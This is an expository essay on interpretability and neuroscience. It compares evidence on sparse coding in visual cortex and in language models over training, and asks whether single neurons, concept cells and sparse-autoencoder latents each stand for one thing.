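There is no agreed level of sparseness that would confirm that V1 uses a sparse code, but a theory can still predict whether sparseness will rise or fall when conditions change. Berkes, White and Fiser (2009) tested two such predictions in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*, and their recordings contradicted both. Four years later, Zylberberg and DeWeese replied that one of the predictions does not follow from every sparse coding model. Language models raise a similar problem. Their activity often becomes sparser during training, but so does the activity of image models trained on random data.

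### Two predictions from a sparse coding model

Berkes and colleagues used a model closely related to Olshausen and Field's, with 48 units for image patches reduced to 36 dimensions. The units produced random samples from the plausible descriptions of a patch rather than the single best one. Berkes and colleagues preferred this version because cortical responses also vary when the same image appears again.

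As the model trained, its responses to 1,800 new patches became steadily sparser by three measures: lifetime sparseness, population sparseness and activity sparseness (the share of units whose activity stays below a threshold). If V1 learns in the same way, its responses should also become sparser as a young animal gains visual experience.

The other prediction is that sparseness should fall when competition between neurons weakens. In the two-unit example used earlier to explain lateral inhibition, the outputs are 0.9 and 0 with competition but 0.9 and 0.7 without it, so population S drops from 1 to 0.03. When Berkes and colleagues weakened the connections between units in their trained model, all three measures of sparseness fell. Sparseness in V1 should therefore be highest in an awake animal and fall under an anaesthetic that weakens the same connections.

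### Recordings from ferrets and rats

To test the first prediction, Berkes and colleagues recorded from V1 in 15 ferrets aged between 29 days, when the eyes open, and 151 days. Each animal watched scenes from a film for 25 minutes while 16 electrodes recorded its responses. All three measures fell with age, with rank correlations of −0.65 for lifetime sparseness, −0.75 for population sparseness and −0.79 for activity sparseness. Responses at different electrodes also became more dependent on one another with age (rank correlation 0.73).

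To test the second prediction, they recorded 39 units in three adult rats, first awake and then at four concentrations of the anaesthetic isoflurane. The rats saw a film from a camera on the head of a person walking in the woods. All three measures of sparseness rose with the concentration. To check that visual signals still reached the cortex, the researchers also showed the rats a flashing screen. Isoflurane weakened both the response to the flashes and the background activity, but the ratio between them did not change significantly.

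Berkes and colleagues concluded that V1 does not actively maximise sparseness. They suggested that the high sparseness values in earlier studies were a side effect of the cells' selectivity or, in most cases, overestimates caused by anaesthesia.

### Problems with the recordings

Each electrode picked up spikes from several cells, and Berkes and colleagues did not separate them. They acknowledged that this makes the measured sparseness too low, but argued that it doesn't affect comparisons between conditions. That is true only if the pooling stays the same across conditions. If each cell responds to just one of ten images, its lifetime S is 1. Combining two such cells that respond to different images gives an S of 0.89, and combining five gives 0.56. If the electrodes picked up more active cells in older ferrets, measured sparseness would fall even if every cell stayed equally selective.

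The rats' firing rates fell under isoflurane, which could by itself raise S, because random variation in spike counts inflates S more when the counts are low. The same effect inflated Vinje and Gallant's single-frame values. In the 25-millisecond bins used for the rats, an unselective cell's expected S rises from 0.50 to 0.67 if its firing drops from 40 to 20 spikes per second. Deleting spikes at random from the awake recordings until their rates matched those under isoflurane would show how much of the increase remains.

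Isoflurane may also not have the effect the prediction assumes. Berkes and colleagues cited evidence that low concentrations leave visual input to the cortex mostly intact but disrupt signals within the cortex. However, one of the papers they cited, by Hentschke and colleagues, reports that volatile anaesthetics strongly reduce cortical firing and increase inhibition through GABA-A receptors, whereas weakening the connections in the model reduces inhibition.

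Extra inhibition could make responses sparser even without competition. If it raised both thresholds in the two-unit example from 0.1 to 0.85, the outputs without competition would be 0.15 and 0, and population S would be 1 again. The increase under isoflurane is therefore weak evidence against sparse coding.

### Networks that start too sparse

Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013), in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, answered the ferret result with SAILnet, the spiking network described earlier. Each unit in SAILnet adjusts its threshold to keep its firing near a target rate. This target and the other settings determine the network's final sparseness, but the network can start out more or less sparse than that.

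They trained two networks of 250 units with the same settings and photographs. One started with high thresholds and strong inhibition, so its units rarely fired. Training lowered the thresholds to bring firing up to the target, and all three measures of sparseness fell. The other network started with lower thresholds and weaker inhibition and became sparser. Both ended with very similar sparseness and V1-like receptive fields.

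Zylberberg and DeWeese imitated the ferret recordings by summing the responses of eight randomly chosen units. Single units changed in the same direction but by smaller amounts. The imitation was rough because neighbouring cells in ferret V1 have similar receptive fields, while the grouped units did not.

They also checked whether the network that became less sparse had learned worse receptive fields. For each of 250 macaque fields, they moved, rotated and resized the model's fields to find the best match. They then did the same using the other macaque fields, to see how good a match they could expect. The two networks did not differ significantly in how well they matched the macaque fields, and both matched them slightly less well than the macaque fields matched each other.

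Olshausen and Field's released code for their own model behaved the same way when Zylberberg and DeWeese changed only the initial size of the dictionary elements. This happens because an element with small values needs a large coefficient to represent a given pattern, and larger coefficients incur a larger sparsity penalty.

In a simple case, the elements have length L and do not overlap, and the objective is half the squared error plus 0.1 times the sum of the coefficients. A unit then becomes active only if its pattern's strength in the image exceeds 0.1/L. The table applies this threshold to an image with four patterns, of strengths 1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1.

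| Length of the elements | Strength needed to activate a unit | Active units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 3 of 4 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 4 of 4 |

In Zylberberg and DeWeese's simulations, the elements' average length settled at about 0.5 whatever its initial value. Elements that started shorter grew, which made activity less sparse, while those that started longer shrank, which made it sparser.

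### What the reply leaves open

The reply shows that a fall in sparseness during development doesn't rule out sparse coding, but not why sparseness fell in the ferrets. To explain the fall, researchers would need evidence that V1 starts out sparser than its eventual level, for example because cells in young ferrets have unusually high thresholds. Without such evidence, sparse coding is compatible with either a rise or a fall, so neither result tests it.

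Learning was probably under way in the ferrets while sparseness fell. Zylberberg and DeWeese considered whether the data might have no bearing on learning, and pointed out that V1 cells in ferrets become more selective for orientation and direction over the same period, and that visual experience during that period affects the adult cortex.

The growing dependence between electrodes is harder to reconcile with SAILnet, because the model's inhibitory connections learn to reduce correlations between units. Zylberberg and DeWeese acknowledged that increasing correlations conflict with the usual argument that an efficient code removes redundancy, and noted that another theory, in which V1 learns what to expect from its surroundings, might fit some of the data better.

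Their explanation also doesn't cover the anaesthesia result, because it relies on changes during learning, and isoflurane acted on adult animals whose visual cortex had already developed. Zylberberg and DeWeese said only that differences between awake and anaesthetised animals "may pose additional challenges for sparse coding models". The best reasons to discount that result are still that isoflurane affects inhibition and firing rates.

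### Sparsity over training checkpoints

The starting state of a language model is easier to establish, because researchers choose it. In a model that uses the ReLU function, random initial weights make a neuron's input about equally likely to be positive or negative, so about half of the model's neurons are active on any token. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022), Li, You and colleagues tracked this share during training in T5-Base, which has 24 MLP layers. By the end of training, an average of 2.7 percent of neurons were active, with individual layers ranging from 1.1 to 12.0 percent. Most of the drop came early.

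Such a low figure could come from a few neurons that are always active while the rest are dead. Li and colleagues ruled this out for the first layer of a trained T5 by recording activity on 409,600 tokens. Every neuron was active at least occasionally, and 93.5 percent were active on fewer than a tenth of the tokens.

Other models also become sparser, but reach different levels. *BitSparse* (2026) found that the share of inactive neurons in a squared-ReLU model with 162 million parameters rose quickly from 50 to 82 percent. In *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained their own T5-Base for 100,000 steps, after which about 70 percent of its neurons were inactive. The level of sparseness therefore depends on details of training as well as on the architecture.

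The answer also depends on how sparseness is measured. Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, trained a six-layer language model and measured its activity in three ways. The table shows the results for the first and last layers at the end of training.

| | First layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons active on an average token | 4.1% | 3.0% |
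| Neurons active at least once in 8,192 tokens | 13.3% | 95.6% |
| Tokens on which the median neuron in use is active, within a passage of 512 | 13.5% | 0.6% |

The first and last layers look almost equally sparse on a single token, but most of the first layer's sparsity comes from neurons that stopped being active during training. Among neurons still in use, about 31 percent are active on an average token in the first layer, compared with 3 percent in the last. As the first layer lost neurons, the remaining ones became active more often, so training made the layer sparser by one measure and less sparse by another.

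Wild and Anderson identified the inactive neurons after 50,000 of a million training steps and kept them silent from then on, with no detectable effect on accuracy. Silencing the same number of randomly chosen neurons made performance collapse.

The set of active neurons can keep changing after the level of sparsity has settled. *Exploring the Benefit of Activation Sparsity in Pre-training* (2024) found that the level settled earlier than the groups of neurons that are active together. *Supernodes and Halos* (2026) found something similar in ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, using an estimate of each neuron's importance for the loss. By the end of training, the top 1 percent of neurons held about 72 percent of a typical layer's estimated importance, but the neurons in this group kept changing until fairly late.

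The circuit for a single behaviour can also become sparser during training. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tracked the neurons that make a verb agree with its subject in Pythia models. After the models had learned agreement, the number of neurons needed to control it generally continued to fall, but it rose substantially in two training runs of the 410-million-parameter model.

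### Random labels and random images

These changes might mean that training finds a sparse description of the data. To test this, Li and colleagues trained image models, in which about 6 percent of neurons are normally active, on data with little or no meaningful structure.

| Training data | Active neurons |
|---|---|
| Real images with random labels | Under 10% in every layer |
| Random pixels in place of real images | Under 10% in every layer |
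| Random pixels and random labels, never repeated | About 10 to 20% in the middle layers |

The last condition is the strictest, because in the others the model could memorise which label went with each image. In this one, every example was new and its label was random, so the model had nothing to memorise and no rule to learn, yet activity still ended far below the initial 50 percent. The data had some effect, since the middle layers were considerably denser than with real images and the first four layers were sparser. Li and colleagues ran these controls only on image models, so the results don't show how much of a language model's sparsity would remain without meaningful text.

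Li and colleagues proposed that the cause lies in how training begins. Each neuron adds its activation aᵢ times a vector vᵢ to the output. At the start, vᵢ is random, so it is as likely to point away from the correct output as towards it. On average it brings the output no closer to the target, but its activity still adds to the error. If the loss is half the squared error, its expected slope with respect to an active neuron's activation is

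aᵢ × (average of ‖vᵢ‖²)

Whatever the labels are, training initially tends to reduce the activity of every active neuron. The proof covers only the last MLP layer at the first training step, because the output vectors depend on the data after that.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues offer an account, based on flat minima, that covers deep networks throughout training. Flat minima are solutions where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, and training tends to favour them. For ReLU networks, the researchers prove that the number of active neurons equals a measure of flatness divided by the average contribution of each active neuron to that measure.

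Part of this result follows from arithmetic. Silent neurons contribute nothing, so if the total is 12 and each active neuron contributes 3, four neurons must be active. The empirical finding is that in image models, the contribution per active neuron grew faster than the total, so the number of active neurons fell. In one of these models, activity became denser again late in training.

They also tried activation functions whose flat part gives a non-zero output. In most layers of an image model, at least 70 percent of neurons ended up on the flat part, and at least 70 percent had non-zero activations. The researchers had modified the model to strengthen the effect, but the result suggests that training favours neurons that don't react to small changes in their input. With ReLU, such neurons also output zero, so sparse activity could be a side effect of this tendency.

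### Models with gated activations

Most current language models use the gated neurons described earlier, with a smooth function such as SiLU in place of ReLU. *Partial Gating Improves Language Modeling in MoE Transformers* (2026) reports that 86 percent of activations were zero in neurons with squared ReLU, while almost none were in gated neurons with SiLU. But counting zeros exaggerates the difference, because removing the weakest half of the activations in a comparable gated model raised its loss by only about 0.1 percent. Removing the weakest 80 percent raised it by 2.6 percent.

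*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski et al., 2025) defines sparsity as the largest share of activations a model can lose while keeping at least 99 percent of its performance. In Gemma 3, this share varied considerably between tasks, so comparing checkpoints by this measure requires using the same tasks throughout.

In *Sparsing Law*, Luo, Song and colleagues (2024) give the clearest evidence that the direction of change in sparseness depends on the activation function. They trained gated models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters and either ReLU or SiLU activations. To measure sparseness, they ignored the neurons that contributed least until perplexity (the exponential of the loss) rose by 1 percent. With more training data, the ReLU models became sparser and the SiLU models became less sparse.

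| Model with 1.2 billion parameters | ReLU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|
| Active neurons after 10 billion tokens, from the fitted curve | 9.8% | 32% |
| Active neurons after 100 billion tokens, from the fitted curve | 9.2% | 38% |
| Limit with unlimited data | 7.8% | 38% |
| Average score on common-sense tasks | 60.0 | 59.6 |
| Average score on reading tasks | 53.2 | 54.8 |

The two versions performed about equally well, so a rise or fall in sparsity doesn't show whether a model has learned the structure of text.

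Luo and colleagues left out the warm-up period at the start of training, when the measure was unstable, so the SiLU models may have become sparser at first. They also chose the cut-off for weak neurons from the last five checkpoints and applied it to all the others. At an earlier checkpoint, the same cut-off might raise perplexity by more or less than 1 percent. Finding a new cut-off for each checkpoint would show whether this affects the trend.

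Researchers can also change a model's sparsity directly. *Stochastic activations* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a SiLU model with ReLU made about 80 percent of activations zero, but the model was no longer competitive. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that sparsity settled within about 1,000 steps under an explicit penalty on activity. At the recommended penalty, more than 30 percent of neurons were inactive for an entire training step of about a million tokens. Sparsity that appears after such an intervention is weak evidence of what the model would have learned without it.

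### How to test a predicted change

Researchers who treat a change in sparseness as evidence should use a model to predict its direction, and the model should start in the same state as the system they are testing. For ferrets, they could measure firing thresholds and inhibition when the eyes open, start SAILnet with matching values, and predict the change before measuring sparseness in older animals. For a language model, the prediction must account for the activation function and the initial weights. If a ReLU model starts with half its neurons active, predicting that this fraction will fall is a weak test, because the same fall occurs in image models trained on random data.

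Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, takes some of the precautions needed to measure change across checkpoints. The study tracks how neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for programming, respond to Python elements such as the "for" loop. It measures how concentrated each response is in the top 5 percent of neurons and compares the result with that from a model of the same architecture with random weights.

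Wilam generated every set of prompts twice and used the difference between the two results as a unit of noise. A response counted as concentrated only if it exceeded the untrained model's value by more than three of these units and was also more repeatable by a set margin. Wilam fixed both margins before taking any readings. The method also gives the smallest change between checkpoints that it can detect.

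But a network with random weights is untrained, so this comparison can't distinguish between what a model learns from text and what training does to any network. As a control with nothing meaningful to encode, researchers could train a second copy of the language model on tokens drawn at random with their usual frequencies, keeping the architecture, activation function and number of steps the same. If 3 percent of neurons were active after training on real text and 8 percent after training on random tokens, only the difference of 5 percentage points would be evidence of adaptation to the structure of text. A comparable control in ferrets would be to raise some animals in the dark. If sparseness fell by the same amount in them, visual learning could not be the explanation.

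## Does each unit stand for one thing?

A unit can be sparsely active and still polysemantic. If a unit responds to dogs in 1 of every 2,000 inputs and to tax law in another 1 of every 2,000, it is active on only 0.1 percent of inputs. Neuroscientists ran into this problem with human brain cells that each seemed to respond to one person. In late 2026, a similar dispute began over neurons in language models.

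### Concept cells

Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in people with severe epilepsy to find out where the seizures start. Fine wires on the electrodes can also record cells in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight such patients. Each patient first saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. In a later session, the researchers showed three to eight different pictures of each person or thing that had made a cell respond.

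One unit in the hippocampus responded to all seven pictures that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston alone, and weakly or not at all to the other pictures. In another patient, a unit responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. Researchers now call these concept cells because the stimuli that activate each cell share a subject rather than a visual pattern.

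Of 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded consistently to different pictures of the same subject. Eight of the 51 had two preferred subjects. However, many units combined spikes from several cells that the researchers could not separate, so a unit's two preferences might belong to different cells. Two of the 30 consistent units that appeared to be single cells had two preferred subjects (7 percent), compared with six of the 21 combined units (29 percent).

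Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not conclude that each cell represents only one thing, partly because they had so quickly found pictures that cells responded to. If each cell responded to just one of 10,000 things, 94 random pictures would include that thing less than 1 percent of the time, and a session with 47 units would usually find no responses. The researchers chose many pictures that the patient would know rather than picking at random, but that is unlikely to fully explain how quickly they found responses.

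A unit's response to both a picture and the written name of the same thing is better evidence that the unit stands for a concept than a response to one picture. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports 314 units that each responded to exactly one picture. Only 86 of them also responded to the written name of what the picture showed.

### What 100 pictures can rule out

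Suppose a cell responds to a share p of all the things a person knows, and experimenters test 100 of them at random. The probability that the cell responds to none is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰

A cell that responds to 3 percent of the things a person knows has a probability of 0.048 of staying silent for all 100 pictures. By the usual 95 percent standard, a cell that stays silent for all 100 could therefore still respond to almost 3 percent of what the person knows, which is almost 300 things if the person knows 10,000.

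| Random pictures, none effective | Highest response rate not ruled out | Number of things out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | about 1,400 |
| 100 | 3% | about 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 30 |

For a cell that responds to one picture out of 100, the limit rises to about 4.7 percent, or 470 things. Showing 1,000 pictures six times each, for one second at a time, would take 100 minutes without pauses, but the sessions with patients lasted about 30 minutes.

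Combining data from many cells gives a more precise estimate of the average share of things a cell responds to, though not of the share for any one cell. Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, did this for 1,425 units from 34 sessions. They assumed that all units respond to the same share of things, and worked out which shares best fit the number of units that responded and the number of pictures that drew a response in each session. Their mean estimate was 0.54 percent. If an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 objects, each cell would respond to about 50 to 150 of them. A typical picture would activate about 5 million of the roughly one billion cells in the medial temporal lobe.

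The estimate depends on how a response is defined. It is 0.54 percent when a response must be more than five standard deviations above the baseline, and 1.2 percent when the threshold is three. The assumption of a shared rate also fits the data imperfectly. At 0.54 percent, about 16 units should respond in a typical session, and about 18 pictures should evoke a response. The actual averages were 8 units and 16 pictures, so fewer units responded than expected, and each responded to more pictures.

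Waydo and colleagues considered the overall agreement very good. But when they left out half of the unresponsive units, in case those units had some other function, the estimate rose to 0.9 percent, or 90 to 270 things per cell. They still regarded their main estimate as an upper limit on the average, because electrodes miss silent cells and the patients saw mostly familiar subjects. Both points could be correct if most cells respond to almost nothing and the cells that researchers call concept cells respond to more than the average.

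Another possibility is that the cells signal that something is recent or familiar. Each cell might then respond to only one or a few of the hundreds of things the memory system is tracking at the time. But what it responds to might change with the person's recent experience, which doesn't fit the idea of a cell with one permanent meaning.

### Related subjects and similar pictures

The label "Jennifer Aniston" was both too broad and too narrow for the unit in the hippocampus. The unit did not respond to pictures of her with the actor Brad Pitt. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that it did respond to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the television series *Friends*. *Encoding of long-term associations through neural unitization* reports other cells in the region that respond to several things, which are usually associated with one another.

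One could count such a cell as standing for two actresses or for one television series. Quian Quiroga and colleagues faced a similar choice with a unit that responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. They counted the two buildings as one subject because the patient had identified both as the Opera House. This was a good reason because it came from the patient's answers, not the unit's activity. Without an independent rule, a researcher who has seen a cell's responses can usually find a label broad enough to cover them.

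The things that activate a cell might also share visual features. *A neuronal code for object representation and memory* argues that cells in the medial temporal lobe respond to regions of a visual feature space, in which pictures with similar features lie close together. A cell could then look selective for a category simply because its members look alike. In *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe*, 106 of 928 cells responded to such a region, which covered 10 to 15 categories on average. This account does not easily explain a response to a written name, but it could apply to many cells that researchers have tested only with pictures.

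### Mixed selectivity

In the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and following rules, many cells respond to combinations of things, such as a particular object during a particular task. Rigotti and colleagues argued in 2013 that this is useful. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* describes their analysis of recordings from monkeys performing a memory task, which showed that a population has more dimensions available when its cells have nonlinear mixed selectivity. A cell has this property when its response to a combination differs from the sum of its responses to the parts.

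A small example shows the benefit. Let a be 1 if the animal sees a face and 0 otherwise, and let b be 1 if the current task is to remember the picture. One cell's activity equals a and another's equals b. A later cell that adds up its inputs with fixed weights and applies a threshold can detect faces, or the memory task, or both together. But no choice of weights lets it detect cases where exactly one of the two is present. With a third cell whose activity is ab, which is 1 only when both are present, the sum

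a + b − 2ab

is 1 in exactly those cases. There are 16 ways to divide the four possible situations into two groups. The later cell can make 14 of them with the first two cells as input and all 16 with the third.

A mixed cell therefore isn't necessarily a sign of overcrowding, and it may not even count as polysemantic. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* points out that a "grandmother cell", which responds to a single person, is a case of nonlinear mixed selectivity because it responds to a combination such as "female, blonde and an actress" but not to any of these properties alone. Such a cell has one meaning if the researcher's list of concepts includes people, but a mixed one if the list includes only their properties.

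It is unclear how much the cortex relies on cells that respond to a mixture of variables. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* describes populations in which the mixture varies continuously from cell to cell, with no separate cell types. But *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* found only limited nonlinear mixing in both areas.

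### What activates a model neuron

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits that about 90 percent of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, which in this kind of model can be positive or negative. Cammarata counts the two signs separately because they have opposite effects on the model's output. In the same audits, about 7 percent of poles had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood.

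Counting poles gives a more favourable figure than counting neurons. If a neuron's two poles were independent, both would have one main job in only 81 percent of neurons. Even those neurons could have two unrelated jobs, one for each sign.

The figure also depends on which activations the researcher examines. Cammarata says that including weak activations mostly adds related subjects and seldom makes a neuron unreadable. In Cammarata's example, a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. In small samples examined more closely, about 97 percent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations were considered.

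Whether a unit stands for one thing therefore depends largely on which subjects count as related. Cammarata proposes that neurons come to respond to new subjects by "recursive generalization", spreading from one subject to neighbouring ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Observing these steps during training is good evidence that the subjects are related, because it doesn't depend on finding a label afterwards. Without the training history, however, a person can connect almost any two subjects by a few small steps.

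Researchers could measure this leniency by showing judges pairs of subjects, some from one neuron and others from two neurons chosen at random, without saying which are which. If the judges called 85 percent of the same-neuron pairs related, but also 60 percent of the random pairs, the 85 percent figure would be much less impressive.

### The low scores of 2023

Earlier researchers reported very different figures. As Cammarata recounts, Bricken and colleagues rated neurons in their one-layer model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. That year, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI used automated descriptions and found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

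These numbers can't be compared directly with the 90 percent figure, because the models, tools and criteria have all changed. The tools alone can make a large difference. One of Cammarata's tools made the *Titanic* neuron appear to have unrelated functions because it analyzed only the preceding text, while the neuron was often responding to text where the next word was "boat".

A better comparison comes from InceptionV1, an older image model in which researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. Cammarata changed the architecture but kept the same size and training data, and judged 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer easily interpretable. The original architecture still produced messy late layers when Cammarata retrained it, so the improvement can't be due only to better tools. Because this result is about image models, it doesn't show how much language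 models have changed since 2023.

### A neuron's role in circuits

For each of a neuron's activations, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons it affected. They then clustered activations with similar circuits into "modes". Texts on different subjects can belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same role in both. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for the overwhelming majority of their effect, but some were still polysemantic.

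The researchers had AI agents write a description of each neuron. They tested the descriptions with the detection and simulation tasks also used for latents, and with a third task:

- **Detection:** a model told activating passages from random text with 95 percent accuracy.
- **Simulation:** a model's predictions for strong activations repaired 73 percent of the restorable damage from silencing the neuron.
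- **Writing new text:** agents used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Despite the detection result, the neuron could also respond to something its description omits. Suppose that half of the test passages activate the neuron, half are random, and the judge classifies every random passage correctly. The judge then needs to recognise only 90 percent of the active passages to reach 95 percent accuracy. The other 10 percent could all have activated the neuron for an unrelated reason. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes, the kind of exception a high score can hide.

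Random text also makes the task easy, because most of it has nothing to do with the description. If a neuron responded only to ski resorts in Colorado, the description "Colorado" would be too broad, but a test on random passages would rarely reveal the error because few of them would be about the state's farms or courts.

A vague description is less likely to produce the simulation result, because the simulation has to predict how strongly the neuron activates on each token. However, the 73 percent is a share of only the restorable part of the increase in loss. If silencing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010, and at most 0.008 of this could be restored, recovering 73 percent would mean recovering about 0.006. The test also covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues justify this limit by reporting that neurons have most of their influence above the 97th percentile of activation and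 below the 3rd. When text written from a description strongly activates a neuron, this confirms that the description identifies one effective input, as the pictures of Aniston did for the unit in the hippocampus, but other inputs might be just as effective.

### What a neuron writes

Shone and Dunlap study a neuron's output. A model neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream, so they ask which concepts that vector contributes. They interpret this vector with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly. The J-lens averages such tables over many positions in text to identify the concepts that an intermediate layer represents.

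Under this reading, two unrelated concepts appeared at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases, as reported earlier. The researchers also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. These findings explain why a neuron can seem to lack a clear meaning when judged by what activates it, but have one when judged by its output. The neuron that adds "John" for both the password program and the Gospel writer has an automated description, based on when it activates, that doesn't mention John.

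The J-lens could affect the count. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions in the text add a lot of noise to the lens's average. Their improved version groups the activations first, gives little weight to groups that produce poor readings, and more reliably finds the intermediate concepts a model uses in its reasoning. Repeating the count with the improved lens would show whether the 1 percent figure depends on which version is used.

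The figures of 90 percent and 1 percent therefore answer different questions:

| | Cammarata | Tigges and colleagues | Shone and Dunlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they examine | Mainly what activates the neuron | Its causes and effects in circuits | What it adds to the residual stream |
| What they count | Poles | Modes of each neuron | Cases in which a neuron is active |
| Sign of a second meaning | An unrelated set of inputs | A separate group of circuits | Two unrelated concepts added at once |
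| The "John" neuron | Two subjects, or one name | One or two modes, depending on the circuits | One concept |

The 1 percent is a share of cases, so a few neurons may often write two concepts at once, or many may do so occasionally. The other 99 percent isn't the share of neurons with one meaning, because a neuron can write different concepts on different occasions. Conversely, a neuron with many kinds of input can have a single effect, just as different events can set off the same alarm.

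All three studies found that most neurons are easier to understand than the 2023 scores suggested. The studies are not fully independent, because Cammarata is also an author of the one by Tigges and colleagues. If superposition is confined to the residual stream, as Linsefors thinks, we would also expect this result, but we still wouldn't know how many neurons have only one job.

### The choice of text

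In neuroscience, the pictures limit what an experiment can find, and text does the same for language models. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that an explanation is valuable if it predicts what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, so the choice of prompts and documents is critical. The post suggests testing the claims about neurons on text of several unusual kinds, including:

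- new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt
- random words strung together
- rare tokens that make models behave strangely
- system prompts and similar documents that receive special emphasis in training
- prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

These cases matter because a neuron might have one function in ordinary text and another in situations that ordinary text seldom contains. By the same arithmetic as for concept cells, if a reader examines 20 random activations of a neuron and finds one subject in all of them, an unrelated function could still account for up to 14 percent of its activations. If the reader sees only the 20 strongest, the calculation gives no limit for the rest. A larger random sample of ordinary text would reduce the uncertainty, but it would not show what the neuron does in kinds of text that the sample leaves out.

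inneratom-ai, who suspects that the router's sorting of tokens makes neurons in mixture-of-experts models look more selective, has announced a labelling study to test the 90 percent figure. Qwen3-32B is a dense model, so the router can't explain Cammarata's estimate for it.

### Scoring the meaning of latents

Researchers who study sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have tried to replace such judgements with a formula. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, start from texts that people have already labelled, for example by part of speech or news topic, so the labels determine in advance what counts as a concept.

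One of their measures takes the 80 units with the highest average activation for each concept and calculates what share of them all the concepts have in common. For four parts of speech, the share was about 38 percent in the language model Gemma 2 2B and 18 percent among the latents of an SAE. But their "neurons" are the individual numbers in the language model's hidden state, not the hidden units of its MLP layers. The result therefore shows that latents are more specialised than those numbers, but not how latents compare with the neurons in the 2026 dispute.

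Their other measure, the separability score, compares the distributions of a unit's activations for k concepts:

D = √[(H(M) − average of H(fᵢ)) / log₂ k]

Here fᵢ is the distribution for concept i, M is the average of these distributions, and H is entropy. D is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose a unit that can only be on or off is on for every text about sport and half of the texts about business. Then H(M) is 0.81, the average entropy of the two distributions is 0.5, and D is 0.56. For the four parts of speech, the average score was 0.34 in the language model, 0.54 for an SAE with about 16,000 latents and 0.60 for one with about 65,000.

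This score measures how well a unit's activation identifies the concept, not whether the unit stands for only one concept. A unit that responds to four concepts at strengths of 1, 2, 3 and 4 would get a perfect score of 1. Fereidouni and colleagues accept this, arguing that a unit may count as monosemantic if its responses to different concepts are clearly distinct.

Rarely active units also have an advantage, because a unit scores 1 whenever all its activations belong to one concept. A unit that is active only once scores 1 whatever it responds to. One that is active twice, at random among four equally common concepts, has a 25 percent chance of scoring 1. Shuffling the labels and recalculating the scores would show how much of the SAEs' advantage comes from sparseness alone.

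Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, note that there is no agreed definition of monosemanticity for latents. Their own score needs no labels. It takes pairs of images that activate a latent and compares the full sets of latents active for each image:

similarity = number of shared latents / number of latents active for either image

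If one image activates latents 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another activates 1, 2, 3 and 5, the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. The latent's score is the average similarity over many pairs. An older method measured image similarity with a separate image model, and its scores depended heavily on which model was used. They were highest with CLIP, which tends to represent all images as similar (the average cosine similarity was 0.52), and lowest with DINOv3, where the average was 0.07.

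The new score avoids this problem but favours concepts whose examples also resemble one another in other ways. A latent for the colour red might be active for a fire engine, a tomato and a sunset. These images would share few other latents, so the latent would get a low score despite having one clear meaning. The Halle Berry unit might do badly on a similar test, because a photograph of her and her written name have little else in common. A low score may therefore indicate either an abstract concept or a latent that mixes several meanings.

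### Deciding in advance what counts as one thing

Before anyone sees a unit's activations, researchers who want to claim that it stands for one thing should set a rule for deciding when two inputs or effects count as the same thing. The rule could come from existing labels, from a subject's own answers, as with the Opera House, or from judges who don't know which examples came from the same unit. Researchers should also say whether they are applying the rule to inputs, circuits or outputs, because the "John" neuron satisfies it for one of these and may not for another.

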